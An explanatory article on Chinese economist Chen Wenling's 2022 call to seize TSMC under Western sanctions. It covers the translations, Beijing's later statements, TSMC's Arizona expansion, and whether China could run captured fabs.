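# Chen Wenling's 2022 call for China to seize TSMC

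## What did Chen Wenling say about TSMC, and in what setting?

On 30 May 2022 the Chinese economist Chen Wenling said in a speech that China must take Taiwan, and seize the chipmaker TSMC, if the West put sanctions on China like those it had just put on Russia. Chen was chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges (CCIEE), a government think tank in Beijing. The remark was a few sentences in a longer talk on US-China relations. News organizations outside China reported it on 7 June, with the word "seize" in headlines.

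Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a company that makes chips other companies have designed. Apple designs the processors for its iPhones, and TSMC produces them in its fabs, the factories that build circuits on silicon wafers. Chiang (2022), in *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company*, put its share of the world's contract chipmaking at over half and its share of advanced chips at over 90%. Governments took an interest in the company largely because of its share of advanced chips. Buyers of the newest chips mostly had no other supplier, whereas buyers of older ones could find another at extra cost and after a delay. Business Insider's report on the speech overstated TSMC's share as more than half of all the world's chipmaking. That figure covers only foundries and leaves out the chips that firms such as Intel make to their own designs.

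The sanctions Chen had in mind followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States and its allies froze the Russian central bank's reserves abroad, cut several large Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, and restricted sales of advanced technology, including chips. In *Deterrence First*, CSIS called these the most comprehensive sanctions on a major economy in more than 70 years. Russia's economy had been the world's eleventh largest, while China's was the second largest.

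The United States was already restricting Chinese technology companies by then, but Chen's condition went well beyond those restrictions. In its story on the speech, which the American shipping trade journal AJOT also ran, Bloomberg noted that measures begun under Donald Trump were making it hard for Huawei's chip-design arm and for SMIC, a large Chinese foundry, to move to more advanced production. These measures were mainly export controls, which limit the sale of certain chips, tools and know-how abroad, and they did not affect China's reserves or its ordinary trade.

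### The speaker and the forum

The Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies, a think tank at Renmin University in Beijing, hosted the forum. Four days earlier, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken had given a long-awaited speech on China policy, *The (Biden) Administration's Approach to the People's Republic of China* (2022). The party-owned newspaper Global Times, in *Hypocrisy and malevolence of US policy toward China* (2022), described heated debate about the speech among Chinese academics, some of whom welcomed parts of it, such as Blinken's assurance that the United States was not looking for conflict or a new Cold War. President Biden had also said in May that the United States would defend Taiwan if China invaded, and a White House official then said this was consistent with existing policy. Chen's speech was at the hardline end of that debate, though Chen does not respond to Blinken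 or Biden by name in any of the English versions.

CCIEE has close ties to the Chinese state but is not a ministry. The National Development and Reform Commission, which draws up China's economic plans, oversees it. According to the trade publication eeNews Europe, it receives both government and private funding, and Chen was its deputy director as well as its chief economist. Former senior officials also hold posts there. NCUSCR, an American body that organizes dialogues with China, lists Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, as CCIEE's vice chairman. CCIEE also has semi-official contact with Americans. In January 2022, four months before Chen's remarks, it held a three-day forum in Hong Kong with the China-United States Exchange Foundation (CUSEF), which is summarized in CUSEF's *Beyond Differences, Towards Cooperation* (2022).

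Being chief economist of CCIEE did not make Chen a spokesperson for Beijing. Bloomberg counted the remarks among the most prominent signs so far that Beijing saw Taiwan's chip industry as a strategic asset, but that is a lot to infer from one economist. Chen was urging the authorities to act, and people rarely urge what they know the government has already decided. If anything, the speech suggests that Chen knew of no settled plan to take TSMC. The post still matters because someone in it may well hear what officials are thinking, and may hope to change it. An outsider cannot tell from the transcript whether Chen was reflecting official thinking or trying to influence it. Chen kept the job after the publicity, at least at first. Two weeks after the foreign reports, a Peking University page announcing Chen's *Russia-Ukraine conflicts* (2022), a paper on how the war was reshuffling the world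 order, still listed Chen as CCIEE's chief economist.

The speech drew no notice abroad for a week, until Guancha, a nationalistic Chinese news site, put the transcript online. Chinascope, in *China's Government Scholar*, an English translation of extracts, dates the Guancha article to 6 June, and the article's web address contains the same date. Bloomberg reported that it went up on Tuesday, 7 June. The Japan Times (2022) carried the Bloomberg story that day and the Taipei Times on 8 June. Bloomberg's date may be the day its reporters found the text.

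### The argument around the remark

Chen mentioned TSMC while discussing supply chains. Chen argued that the United States had begun the "strategic containment and suppression" of China, and that China therefore had to bring its supply chains under its own control before the pressure grew. Chen advised China to identify which of its advantages would most frighten its opponents and cause them irreversible losses. Chen also said China should delay, for as long as possible, any attempt to cut it off from foreign suppliers, scientific cooperation and innovation elsewhere.

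Chen turned to the subject of Taiwan only after that. Chen said that if the West imposed "destructive" sanctions on China like those on Russia, China must recover the island and, in rebuilding its industrial and supply chains, seize TSMC. Chen added that the company was speeding up its "transfer" to the United States, where it was to build six factories, and that China must not let the transfer succeed.

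TSMC fits both halves of the advice, and Chen did not say which mattered more. A China under sanctions would need chips, and TSMC made the best ones. The United States and its allies needed the same chips, so whoever held the company could withhold them. China would need working fabs to supply itself, but not to deprive its opponents of chips. The complaint about six American factories fits better with the aim of depriving opponents, since every advanced fab in Arizona would make the United States less dependent on whoever controlled Taiwan.

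The rest of the advice concerned Russia and Europe. Chen wanted China to support Moscow "openly, reasonably and by every possible means", with more trade and with military cooperation such as the two countries' recent joint air exercises, and to link its Belt and Road infrastructure program with the Eurasian Economic Union, Russia's trade bloc. Chen predicted that Europe would face food, energy and refugee crises, and said China could win it over by offering help. eeNews Europe interpreted the advice on Russia and Europe as a plan to isolate the United States.

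### Seize, get hold of, reclaim

Chen spoke in Chinese, so any argument about the exact wording of the English quotations depends on the translators' choices. Four versions appeared, and they agree in most places.

AJOT and eeNews Europe use "recover" for Taiwan, Chinascope uses "take back" and Business Insider uses "reclaim". All three verbs imply that the island was China's before, which is Beijing's standing position, and the differences between them don't matter here. For TSMC, three versions use "seize" and Chinascope uses "get hold of". Straight after a sentence about taking back Taiwan, "get hold of" can hardly mean buying the company or pressuring its managers, though it could on its own. "Seize" therefore conveys the sense fairly, even if the Chinese verb may have sounded less violent.

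Other differences are more substantive. In the Bloomberg and eeNews Europe versions, Chen wanted China to seize TSMC. In the other two, Chen wanted it to seize TSMC and companies like it, which would include much of Taiwan's electronics industry. The versions also differ on the American factories. Bloomberg's translation is "We must not let all the goals of the transfer be achieved," which could mean that some of the move might go ahead. Chinascope's is absolute: "We absolutely cannot let their goal of transfer be achieved."

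The versions also differ in what the word "if" applies to. eeNews Europe puts Taiwan and TSMC in one sentence, with sanctions as the condition for both. In the other three versions, the condition applies to the sentence about Taiwan. A new sentence then begins about supply chains and TSMC, and the demand to stop the transfer has no condition attached. The news reports treated the whole passage as conditional, which is the natural reading of the part about seizure, since China could hardly take TSMC's Taiwanese fabs without taking Taiwan. But Chen wanted to stop the move to America with or without sanctions. Guancha's headline, which eeNews Europe translates as "We can't let TSMC move to the US", also suggests this. Chinese readers were therefore presented with a warning that China was losing TSMC, while readers abroad were presented with a threat to seize the company.

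### Why would anyone sanction China?

Western governments sanctioned Russia for invading Ukraine. China had not invaded anyone as of May 2022, and Bloomberg's reporters pointed out that it was unclear how Chen's scenario could arise. Business Insider noted that Chen had not explained why or when the United States would impose such sanctions.

Chen's statement would be circular if the sanctions were a response to a Chinese attack on Taiwan, the most obvious cause, because China would be taking Taiwan in response to sanctions for trying to take it. The statement makes sense only if the first move is something smaller. For example, China might blockade the island, the West might respond with every sanction it had used on Russia, and China might then decide to take the island. Chen did not describe such a sequence.

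Sanctions could also have arisen from the war in Ukraine. Chen was telling China to help Russia openly, and Western governments might have punished China for it. Taiwan would then have suffered because of a dispute over another country's war. This explanation is coherent, but it does not appear in the passages Chinascope translated.

A simpler answer is that Chen believed Washington meant to hold China down whatever China did, and so could expect sanctions without any provocation. Many others in China had similar worries. Zhao (2022), in *俄乌冲突对中美关系的影响论析*, a paper on the war's effect on US-China relations, argued that Washington was using the conflict to tie China to Russia in the public mind and was building a system of economic warfare with sanctions at its core. Global Times' *West's potential sanctions on China over island won't work* (2022), an opinion piece published three days after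 the invasion, discussed possible sanctions over Taiwan. A researcher with ties to China's central bank, in an article available in English as CSIS's *Logical Analysis of U.S. Financial Sanctions and China's Contingency Plans*, recommended preparations that included deeper ties with the world economy, better relations with America's allies and reform of the international monetary system. These proposals were far more cautious than Chen's call to seize TSMC, though both responded to the same fear.

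The fear may not have been realistic. Based on how Western governments had behaved over Ukraine, CSIS concluded in *Deterrence First* that Washington and its allies would probably not impose similar sanctions on China.

The remark is easier to understand as a threat than as a forecast. eeNews Europe thought it might be a diplomatic warning to the United States, and a reply to an American military journal article that had proposed destroying TSMC's fabs if China invaded. Such a warning would aim to deter sanctions by making their consequences too severe. It also reverses a common argument about Taiwan. In *The U.S. Deterrence Strategy and the Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, Zuo, writing from Chen's host university, argued that the support for Ukraine and the punishment of Moscow had had a "powerful deterrent effect" on China over Taiwan. On that account, the prospect of sanctions holds China back.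 Chen's sentence is about what happens once sanctions are imposed, when China would have less reason to hold back because it had already been punished. The logic is sound, but the audience counts against the diplomatic reading. Chen was telling a Chinese forum, in Chinese, what China should do, and the text reached foreigners only because a Chinese news site published it and Bloomberg noticed.

### Did TSMC ever belong to China?

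Chen justified seizing TSMC by saying it "originally belonged to China". This is wrong as company history. Morris Chang founded TSMC in Taiwan in 1987 with $145 million in starting capital, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center, which drew on Chang's autobiography. Taiwan's government invested $70 million through its Development Fund and received 48.3% of the shares. The Dutch electronics company Philips took 27.6%, and Taiwanese companies, with Formosa Plastics among the largest, held the remaining 24.1%. None of the investors came from mainland China. A team of chip researchers from the Taiwanese government's Industrial Technology Research Institute also moved to the new company.

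Philips had the strongest foreign claim on TSMC in its early years. Its investment terms let it buy shares from the other shareholders until it held 51%, which would have made TSMC a Philips subsidiary. Philips asked to use that right in 1989. After talks that lasted until 1992, it settled for 40%, which made it the largest shareholder but didn't give it control. TSMC's shares began trading in Taiwan in 1994 and in New York in 1997, largely so that Philips and the Taiwanese government could sell their shares. The government kept selling until 2005, when Chang asked it to stop. It now holds 6.38% and is still the largest single shareholder.

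Chen may instead have been making a claim about sovereignty, that Taiwan is part of China and so what is in Taiwan is Chinese. Business Insider's translation refers to companies that "rightfully belong to China", and both translations presumably render the same Chinese phrase. Read this way, the claim applies equally to every other business in Taiwan and adds nothing to Beijing's claim to the island, which the government in Taipei rejects. Accepting Beijing's claim would not make China the owner of TSMC. A state can rule a territory without owning the companies there, and to take TSMC, China would have to expropriate investors in many countries.

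### The six factories

Chen's figure of six plants came from the press, which reported in May 2021 that TSMC was considering building as many as six in the United States. When Chen spoke, TSMC had announced one, in Arizona. It had bought more land than one fab needed, but a spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider only that "Phase One" was in motion. Chen mistook the top of a reported range for a fixed plan, and eeNews Europe also described six fabs as something TSMC intended.

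"Transfer" was also misleading, because TSMC was adding a factory abroad without closing any in Taiwan. The American money was not in place either. The Biden administration wanted $52 billion for domestic chip research and production, but the bill was still waiting for approval in June 2022.

Chen was more accurate about the direction TSMC was moving. In December 2022, TSMC held a ceremony for the arrival of tools at its first Arizona fab and announced a second, for the more advanced 3-nanometer generation of chips (Taipei Times, 2022). By the end of that year, people in Taiwan were voicing the same worry as Chen, which they called "de-Taiwanization". In 2025, TSMC promised another $100 billion of American investment.

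## How did Taiwan, the United States and Beijing respond?

A TSMC representative declined to comment on Chen's remarks, according to the Bloomberg story in AJOT. There is no known reply from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, its Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China, or any Taiwanese legislator. The Taipei Times ran a slightly shortened version of Bloomberg's story as *Chinese action on TSMC advocated by economist* and added no comment from a Taiwanese official. Bloomberg quoted nobody from the US or Chinese governments, though American officials, members of Congress or China's Foreign Ministry may have commented elsewhere.

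Most of the direct response came from journalists and analysts, who disagreed about what kind of statement Chen had made. Stratfor's *China* (2022), a note the risk-analysis firm published the day Bloomberg's story came out, described a warning that China "may need to" seize TSMC, which is weaker than the "must" in Bloomberg's translation. The Register, a British technology site, read the remarks as a proposal for retaliation, which follows from the condition Chen attached. Tom's Hardware's *"We Must Seize TSMC" Urges Senior Chinese Economist* went furthest. Relying only on Bloomberg's report of Chen's speech, it asserted that China's government had an "intense craving" to control TSMC and inferred that a growing faction in China would rather take Taiwan than catch up in chipmaking by normal means.

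Some official statements from 2022 look like replies to Chen Wenling but had other causes. On 8 June, the day the Taipei Times ran the story, Taiwan's top trade negotiator, John Deng, dismissed fears of a "hollowing-out" of the island's chip industry. He was defending a new trade initiative with the United States (Focus Taiwan, *Economic initiative with U.S. will not damage Taiwan's semiconductors*, 2022). In October the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, Chen Ming-tong, discussed what would happen to TSMC in an invasion. Taiwan News reported that he was responding to a story about American contingency plans.

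### Was seizing TSMC Chinese policy?

Beijing's policy was already to bring Taiwan under its control, by force if necessary, whether or not the West imposed sanctions. A successful invasion would have put TSMC's Taiwanese fabs in Chinese hands even if no one had singled them out. Chen added a trigger, Western sanctions, and a specific target, TSMC. Neither was part of the chip policy Bloomberg described in its report on the speech. Under that policy, President Xi Jinping wanted China to become self-sufficient in technology, and had chosen Vice Premier Liu He to lead an effort to help Chinese chipmakers overcome American restrictions.

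Beijing's official answer was still self-sufficiency in November 2026, when Taiwan's government was considering tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. These controls would be much milder than Russia-style sanctions but would target the same weakness. Zhu Fenglian, a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, did not threaten TSMC in response. Zhu said the mainland would pursue "self-reliance and strength in science and technology" and that attempts to contain it would fail, according to Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S.* (2026).

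The regular press briefings of the Taiwan Affairs Office, the part of China's cabinet that deals with the island, are a much better guide to Beijing's public position than Chen's speech. Since 2024 the office's spokespeople have repeatedly complained about the transfer that Chen wanted to stop. They blame the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which governs Taiwan and which Beijing accuses of seeking formal independence.

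In December 2024, after reports that Washington had asked TSMC to move advanced production to the United States, Zhu called the company the DPP's "pledge of allegiance" to the Americans. According to Global Times' *Mainland spokesperson warns of harm to Taiwan's industries* (2024), Zhu also cited a view from Taiwan that TSMC would sooner or later become an "American Semiconductor Manufacturing Company". Two months later, when American media reported that TSMC might buy a stake in Intel, Beijing accused Taiwan of giving its chip industry away as a "souvenir", according to The Edge Malaysia's *China says Taiwan seeks to give away chip industry to US* (2025). The state newspaper China Daily used the term "protection fee" instead. In *Hollowing out of TSMC not beneficial for Taiwan* (2025), its reporters Zhang and Shi reported doubts in Taiwan that the fee would secure enough American protection.

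The nickname "USMC" came up at a briefing in July 2026, when a journalist asked about worries in Taiwan that TSMC was becoming an American company. Spokesperson Chen Binhua replied that the worries would increasingly come true if the DPP continued on its path, according to Global Times' *Taiwan island's DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island's competitive industries* (2026). Zhu repeated the argument on 2 December 2026 about a reported TSMC plan to spend $22.6 billion on chip facilities in Texas. The state broadcaster CCTV quoted Zhu as calling the DPP a willing "cash machine" for the return of manufacturing to America.

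Chen Wenling and these spokespeople all object to the transfer, but Chen called on China to stop it, while the Taiwan Affairs Office has mostly tried to persuade people in Taiwan that it harms them. In December 2025, for example, the office urged "all sectors of Taiwan society" to oppose their government's approach, after the US commerce secretary had reportedly spoken of moving the island's whole chip supply chain to America. Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office* has an English version of that statement.

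In these briefings, Beijing offers Taiwanese companies business. In June 2026 Chen Binhua invited them to invest on the mainland, where they would find a "stable, open and innovation-driven environment", according to Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026). Chen Binhua repeated the invitation in October while rejecting reports that TSMC had asked suppliers to look for alternatives to Chinese rare earths, metals needed for chipmaking. Global Times' *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives* (2026) quoted the spokesperson as welcoming Taiwan's industry to help strengthen "the Chinese nation's economy".

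Zhu's statements of December 2024, November 2026 and December 2026 contain no call for China to seize TSMC, and neither do Chen Binhua's of June, July and October 2026. Chen Binhua does use the word "seizing" in his July statement, but to describe what he says the United States is doing with the DPP's help. These are only some of Chinese officials' statements about Taiwan, and another official may have repeated Chen Wenling's call. The spokespeople also have a good reason to avoid it. They are trying to convince Taiwanese voters that TSMC is safer at home than in Arizona, and a threat to take the company would greatly weaken that argument. The absence of the call from their statements shows that seizure is not part of Beijing's message on TSMC, but it cannot show what Chinese planners intend to do with the company in a war.

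### A signal from the state or one person's opinion?

Bloomberg inferred that Beijing sees Taiwan's chip industry as a strategic asset. That could be true even if nobody in the government had asked Chen to speak. Concluding that the state was using Chen to deliver a threat would require more evidence.

On the available evidence, the call to seize TSMC was more likely Chen's own opinion than a message from the leadership. The authorities at least tolerated it, since Chen's think tank, CCIEE, answers to the state's planning agency, and Guancha published the transcript in a country that censors its news sites. But Chinese censors often let nationalist commentators go further than officials do, and a government that wanted Washington to believe the threat would have had reason to let someone with more authority repeat it.

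Chen's agreement with Beijing's spokespeople about the transfer is also weak evidence that Chen was speaking for the state, because many people in Taiwan hold the same view. TVBS News' *KMT legislator warns of TSMC's U.S. investment risks* (2025) reported that Ko Ju-chun, a legislator from the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, warned of a shift in Taiwan's "economic lifeline" after TSMC announced its $100 billion American expansion in March 2025. Ko could have reached that worry without Chen, and so could Beijing's spokespeople, who often cite Taiwanese critics.

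The DPP responded to the KMT's criticism by accusing it of having been too relaxed about Chinese money. DPP spokespeople recalled that in 2015 the chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese technology group, had boasted of wanting to buy TSMC, and that Ma Ying-jeou, the KMT president at the time, had talked of trusting China. This is a partisan account, but it is a reminder that Chinese interest in owning TSMC predated Chen's speech and did not always involve force. The DPP also pointed out that TSMC had remained Taiwanese after building factories in Singapore, Japan and the Chinese city of Nanjing. TVBS News' *TSMC head rejects American TSMC fears amid expansion push* (2025) reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, similarly assured shareholders in June 2025 that the company would not become "American TSMC" and that its intellectual property would stay protected.

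### What happened to the transfer?

TSMC's American expansion has become much larger since 2022, for reasons unrelated to Chen. The House of Representatives passed the chip-subsidy bill, the CHIPS and Science Act, by 243 votes to 187 on 28 July 2022, and President Biden signed it in August. It provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors and about $200 billion for scientific research, according to the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes. Most of the chip money was for factories in the United States, and foreign companies could apply.

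Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs welcomed the Act because it would give Taiwanese companies local support as they expanded abroad. The ministry expected these companies to keep developing and making their most advanced chips in Taiwan. It saw the Act as help for a Taiwanese company from its biggest customer, while Chen saw the loss of a Chinese asset.

TSMC first committed $12 billion to one Arizona plant in 2020, according to Faisal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (2026). The March 2025 announcement brought the total to $165 billion. On 16 July 2026, Wei added another $100 billion for chipmaking and packaging, which assembles finished chips into usable components, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). This brought the total to $265 billion.

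TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, attributed the latest increase to demand for AI chips, which the company expects to stay strong for years (Yang, 2026, *TSMC sees structural AI growth, expands Arizona capex*). American trade policy also encouraged expansion. In January 2026 the New York Times reported that Washington and Taipei were close to a deal in which the United States would cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15% and TSMC would build at least five more Arizona plants. Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office called this "economic plundering", in Taiwan Security Monitor's translation. The US State Department, by contrast, welcomed TSMC's extra $100 billion and linked the investment to national security in a statement to Voice of America for *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026).

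On 4 December 2026 TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab, with President Trump attending. Trump told the crowd that the investment had reached $365 billion, but the company then confirmed that the total was still $265 billion, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026). EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) instead reports that Wei announced the extra $100 billion at the ceremony. It adds that the latest formal statements from TSMC and the US government still give $265 billion, so that is the figure to use for now.

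Much of the money TSMC plans to invest in the United States has yet to leave Taiwan. The company needs its government's approval to put capital into its American subsidiary. By July 2026 Taipei had approved six such investments, worth $44 billion in total, according to the Global Times report on the "USMC" briefing. That is about a sixth of the planned sum, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the subsidiary can also pay for construction with subsidies, loans and its own revenue. Taiwan's government could still slow the transfer by withholding approval for further investments.

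TSMC has started building five fabs in Arizona, one short of the six Chen mentioned. Faisal puts the full plan at 12 plants for making and packaging chips, plus a research center. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), TSMC aims to begin volume production of 3-nanometer chips at the second fab in the second half of 2027 and has given no public production date for the fifth. TSMC began mass-producing 3-nanometer chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so Arizona will be more than four years behind even if the second fab meets that target.

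## Could China run TSMC after seizing it?

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said China could not run the company after seizing it. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he told CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022) in an interview broadcast on 31 July, two months after Chen's speech. He argued that an invasion would make the fabs "non-operable" because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering software.

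Liu was not openly replying to Chen. The interviewer, Fareed Zakaria, never mentioned Chen or any other Chinese call to take the company. He asked whether China's reliance on Taiwanese chips endangered the island or protected it, and raised only as a hypothetical that Beijing might decide it needed "total control" of TSMC. *No winners if China invades* (Kao, 2022), in the Taipei Times, reported this as something Beijing actually says. TechSpot's *TSMC chairman says "nobody can control TSMC by force"* mentioned Chen's call alongside the interview, which may have made Liu's words look like an answer to it.

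TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, was blunter when a reporter for the American program 60 Minutes asked him in October 2022 what would happen if China's priority were to nationalize the company. "Everything will be destroyed," he replied, according to *The persistent threat of China invading Taiwan*. Chang was talking about war damage, which a quick surrender might avoid, whereas Liu claimed that even undamaged fabs would stop. As chairman, Liu naturally wanted Beijing to think an invasion would gain it nothing, but outsiders can check most of his argument against what a fab needs to run.

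### What would stop first?

Electricity would probably fail first. A power cut ruins partly finished wafers and stops the air filters in the clean rooms, the sealed halls where a speck of dust can spoil a chip. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023), a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, points out that Taiwan's fabs rely on power plants that need shipments of coal and gas. An occupier that controlled the sea could bring in fuel again, so power would be a problem mainly during the fighting and just after it.

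The next problem would be the staff. Wang Ting-yu, a Taiwanese legislator, told 60 Minutes that even a sausage company needs a recipe and people who know how to use it. Collins and Erickson expect that some engineers would refuse to work for a company under Beijing's control and that others might quietly sabotage equipment. Even half-hearted work could badly reduce output, because advanced chipmaking tolerates little error. Many Taiwanese executives are American citizens or have children who are, which would give them a reason to leave if they could.

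A fab with power and willing staff could run on stockpiled supplies for a while. It would then need more specialty chemicals, including photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing circuits. Collins and Erickson trace these chemicals to a handful of mostly Japanese suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Bloomberg's sources said in 2024 that these machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. TSMC does some of the routine maintenance itself under a joint service contract, so the machines might not stop immediately if ASML's engineers left. TSMC had also bought more of them than any other chipmaker, and an occupier could strip some for parts to keep others running.

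Chip designs would probably be the last thing to run short. Most designers use American or British software, but chips already in production have finished designs. Apple and Nvidia would presumably stop sending new designs. Chinese companies could replace them as customers after adapting their own chips to TSMC's production process, which takes time and usually requires the foundry's help.

Under Chen's condition for a seizure, Russia-style sanctions would already be in force when China took the island, which would make the supply problem worse. Governments that had just cut China off from advanced technology would be unlikely to keep supplying fabs that China had captured, and servicing would be an obvious thing to stop. In April 2024, Washington was already pressing the Netherlands to limit ASML's servicing of some equipment in China, according to DW's *消息人士：一旦中国侵台 ASML可远程瘫痪台积电EUV* (2024).

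### Could ASML switch off its machines?

Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing anonymous people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Two of the people said American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments. Two others said ASML had assured Dutch officials it could shut the machines down remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion to judge the risk.

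ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment on the remote shutoff, so the evidence for it comes from unnamed sources. TNW (2024), a technology news site, also got no comment from ASML. It noted that ASML's website says the company's software "steers and controls" all its lithography machines, and guessed that the code might well include a kill switch. The website's statement makes a shutoff plausible but does not confirm one.

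A remote shutoff command would also have to reach the machines before anyone cut the fabs' outside connections. If it failed, the machines would still stop eventually for lack of spare parts. The shutoff therefore mainly affects how soon China would lose the machines and whether it could use them first. Liu's argument depends on neither the shutoff nor the proposal in an American military journal to deter an invasion by threatening to destroy the fabs. Hetzner (2022), in *Apple chipmaker boss Mark Liu warns a Chinese invasion of Taiwan*, thought Liu "indirectly" agreed with that proposal.

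### What could China gain anyway?

Liu's argument is about running the fabs. China might also want TSMC to learn from its equipment and staff, deny chips to other countries, or stop the company from moving production abroad. Each aim would require something different from a captured fab.

Running the fabs is more realistic for older chips, which do not need EUV. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes 7-nanometer chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type, by printing several patterns in turn on the same wafer. TSMC also made its first 7-nanometer chips, in 2018, without EUV. Printing several patterns is slow and produces more defective chips. In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) write that the method becomes steadily less competitive at 5 nanometers and below.

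China could use more 7-nanometer production immediately. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited capacity holds back China's AI chips more than any weakness in design. James (2026) reports in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* that SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that revenue reached another record, $3.19 billion, in the third quarter. These figures cover all of SMIC's lines, most of which make simpler chips, but they suggest that almost any working fab would find Chinese customers.

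China could also learn from captured equipment. Gilli and colleagues considered what it could gain from a single EUV machine, after the US Commerce Department told ASML in June 2026 that it suspected one had reached China. ASML denied this (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*), and no evidence for it is public. Gilli and colleagues concluded that a machine would help China learn about components faster and reveal some design choices, but would not provide the experience of making thousands of processes work together or the supplier relationships needed to build more. Seizing TSMC would give China many machines and possibly the people who operate them, which is a much better starting point. But TSMC's engineers know how to use ASML's machines, which is different from knowing how to build them.

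Denying chips to rivals is the easiest aim to achieve, because China could do it even if the fabs were idle or ruined. But China would suffer too. Liu told CNN that Chinese customers made up about 10% of TSMC's business and would suddenly lose their most advanced components. Using the chips to bargain would require working fabs, because China would need to be able to offer to resume supplies in return for concessions. Wang Ting-yu described a plan of this kind, saying that "some" Chinese Communists, whom he did not name, wanted to occupy TSMC and withhold its chips until the United States, Japan and Europe obeyed.

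To stop TSMC's move abroad, China would need control of the company's management more than control of its factories. Whoever controlled the headquarters in Taiwan could halt new investment in Arizona and stop sending engineers there. However, the US government would be unlikely to let a Chinese-controlled TSMC run the fabs already in Arizona.

The clearest motive in Chen's words is to stop TSMC from moving production to the United States. Chen's words also support running the fabs as a motive, since Chen wanted to rebuild China's supply chains. They only imply a wish to deny TSMC to others, and nothing in the translated passages suggests taking TSMC to study its equipment.

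### How far have China's own chipmakers come?

SMIC has improved a lot since 2022 but has not caught up. It makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor with its best known process, N+3. The research firm SemiAnalysis took one of these processors apart and found wires as little as 32.5 nanometers apart, closer together than in Intel's most advanced process, 18A. The chip still had 38% lower transistor density than 18A, according to James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, describes N+3 as still a 7-nanometer-class process, well behind foreign rivals in efficiency.

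The bigger change is in lithography machines. In July 2026 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type that Chinese chipmakers can legally use. SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers were due to receive the first machines by the end of the year. The machines can print 28-nanometer features in one exposure and reach 7 nanometers with repeated exposures, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest': Analysts wrote off China's chipmaking ambitions* (2026). A forecast a month earlier had put commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s.

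Whether the forecast was wrong depends on what counts as commercial scale. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, expected only limited deployment, and James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, put output at about five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. Five a year would replace little of the equipment in TSMC's older fabs. But Chinese toolmakers are stronger in other steps, such as etching and depositing layers of material, and could probably do more to keep a captured 7-nanometer line running than they could have in 2022.

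A Chinese EUV machine is much further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers, who had studied older machines. By August 2026 the prototype had not produced any chips. In October a Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, presented an EUV light source, one component of such a machine, and promised to bring it to market in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubted China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. The DUV forecast is a reason not to rely too much on such estimates. For now, though, if China seized TSMC, it could not replace the machines that make TSMC's best chips.

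China's own progress in chipmaking also weakens the case for seizure. As Chinese companies get better at making chips and the tools to produce them, they could make more use of captured fabs but would need them less.

### Could China get TSMC without invading?

TSMC already makes 16-nanometer chips at a fab in Nanjing, which Beijing could expropriate without military action. The company's current chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026 that the plant had strong support from local authorities and faced no risk to its assets, according to Howard Liu (2026) in *'Not afraid'*. Beijing may well have judged that the fab is worth more with TSMC's engineers and suppliers supporting it.

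Collins and Erickson describe how China could take the whole company while keeping its suppliers. In their scenario, set in 2027, China holds months of live-fire exercises around Taiwan and makes ships and aircraft stop for inspection. Insurers warn shipping companies away, and food and fuel run low. Xi Jinping meanwhile assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe. TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, and Chinese state investors offer to buy 51% of the company. China will protect traffic to the island if TSMC and Taipei agree, but the exercises may continue if they refuse.

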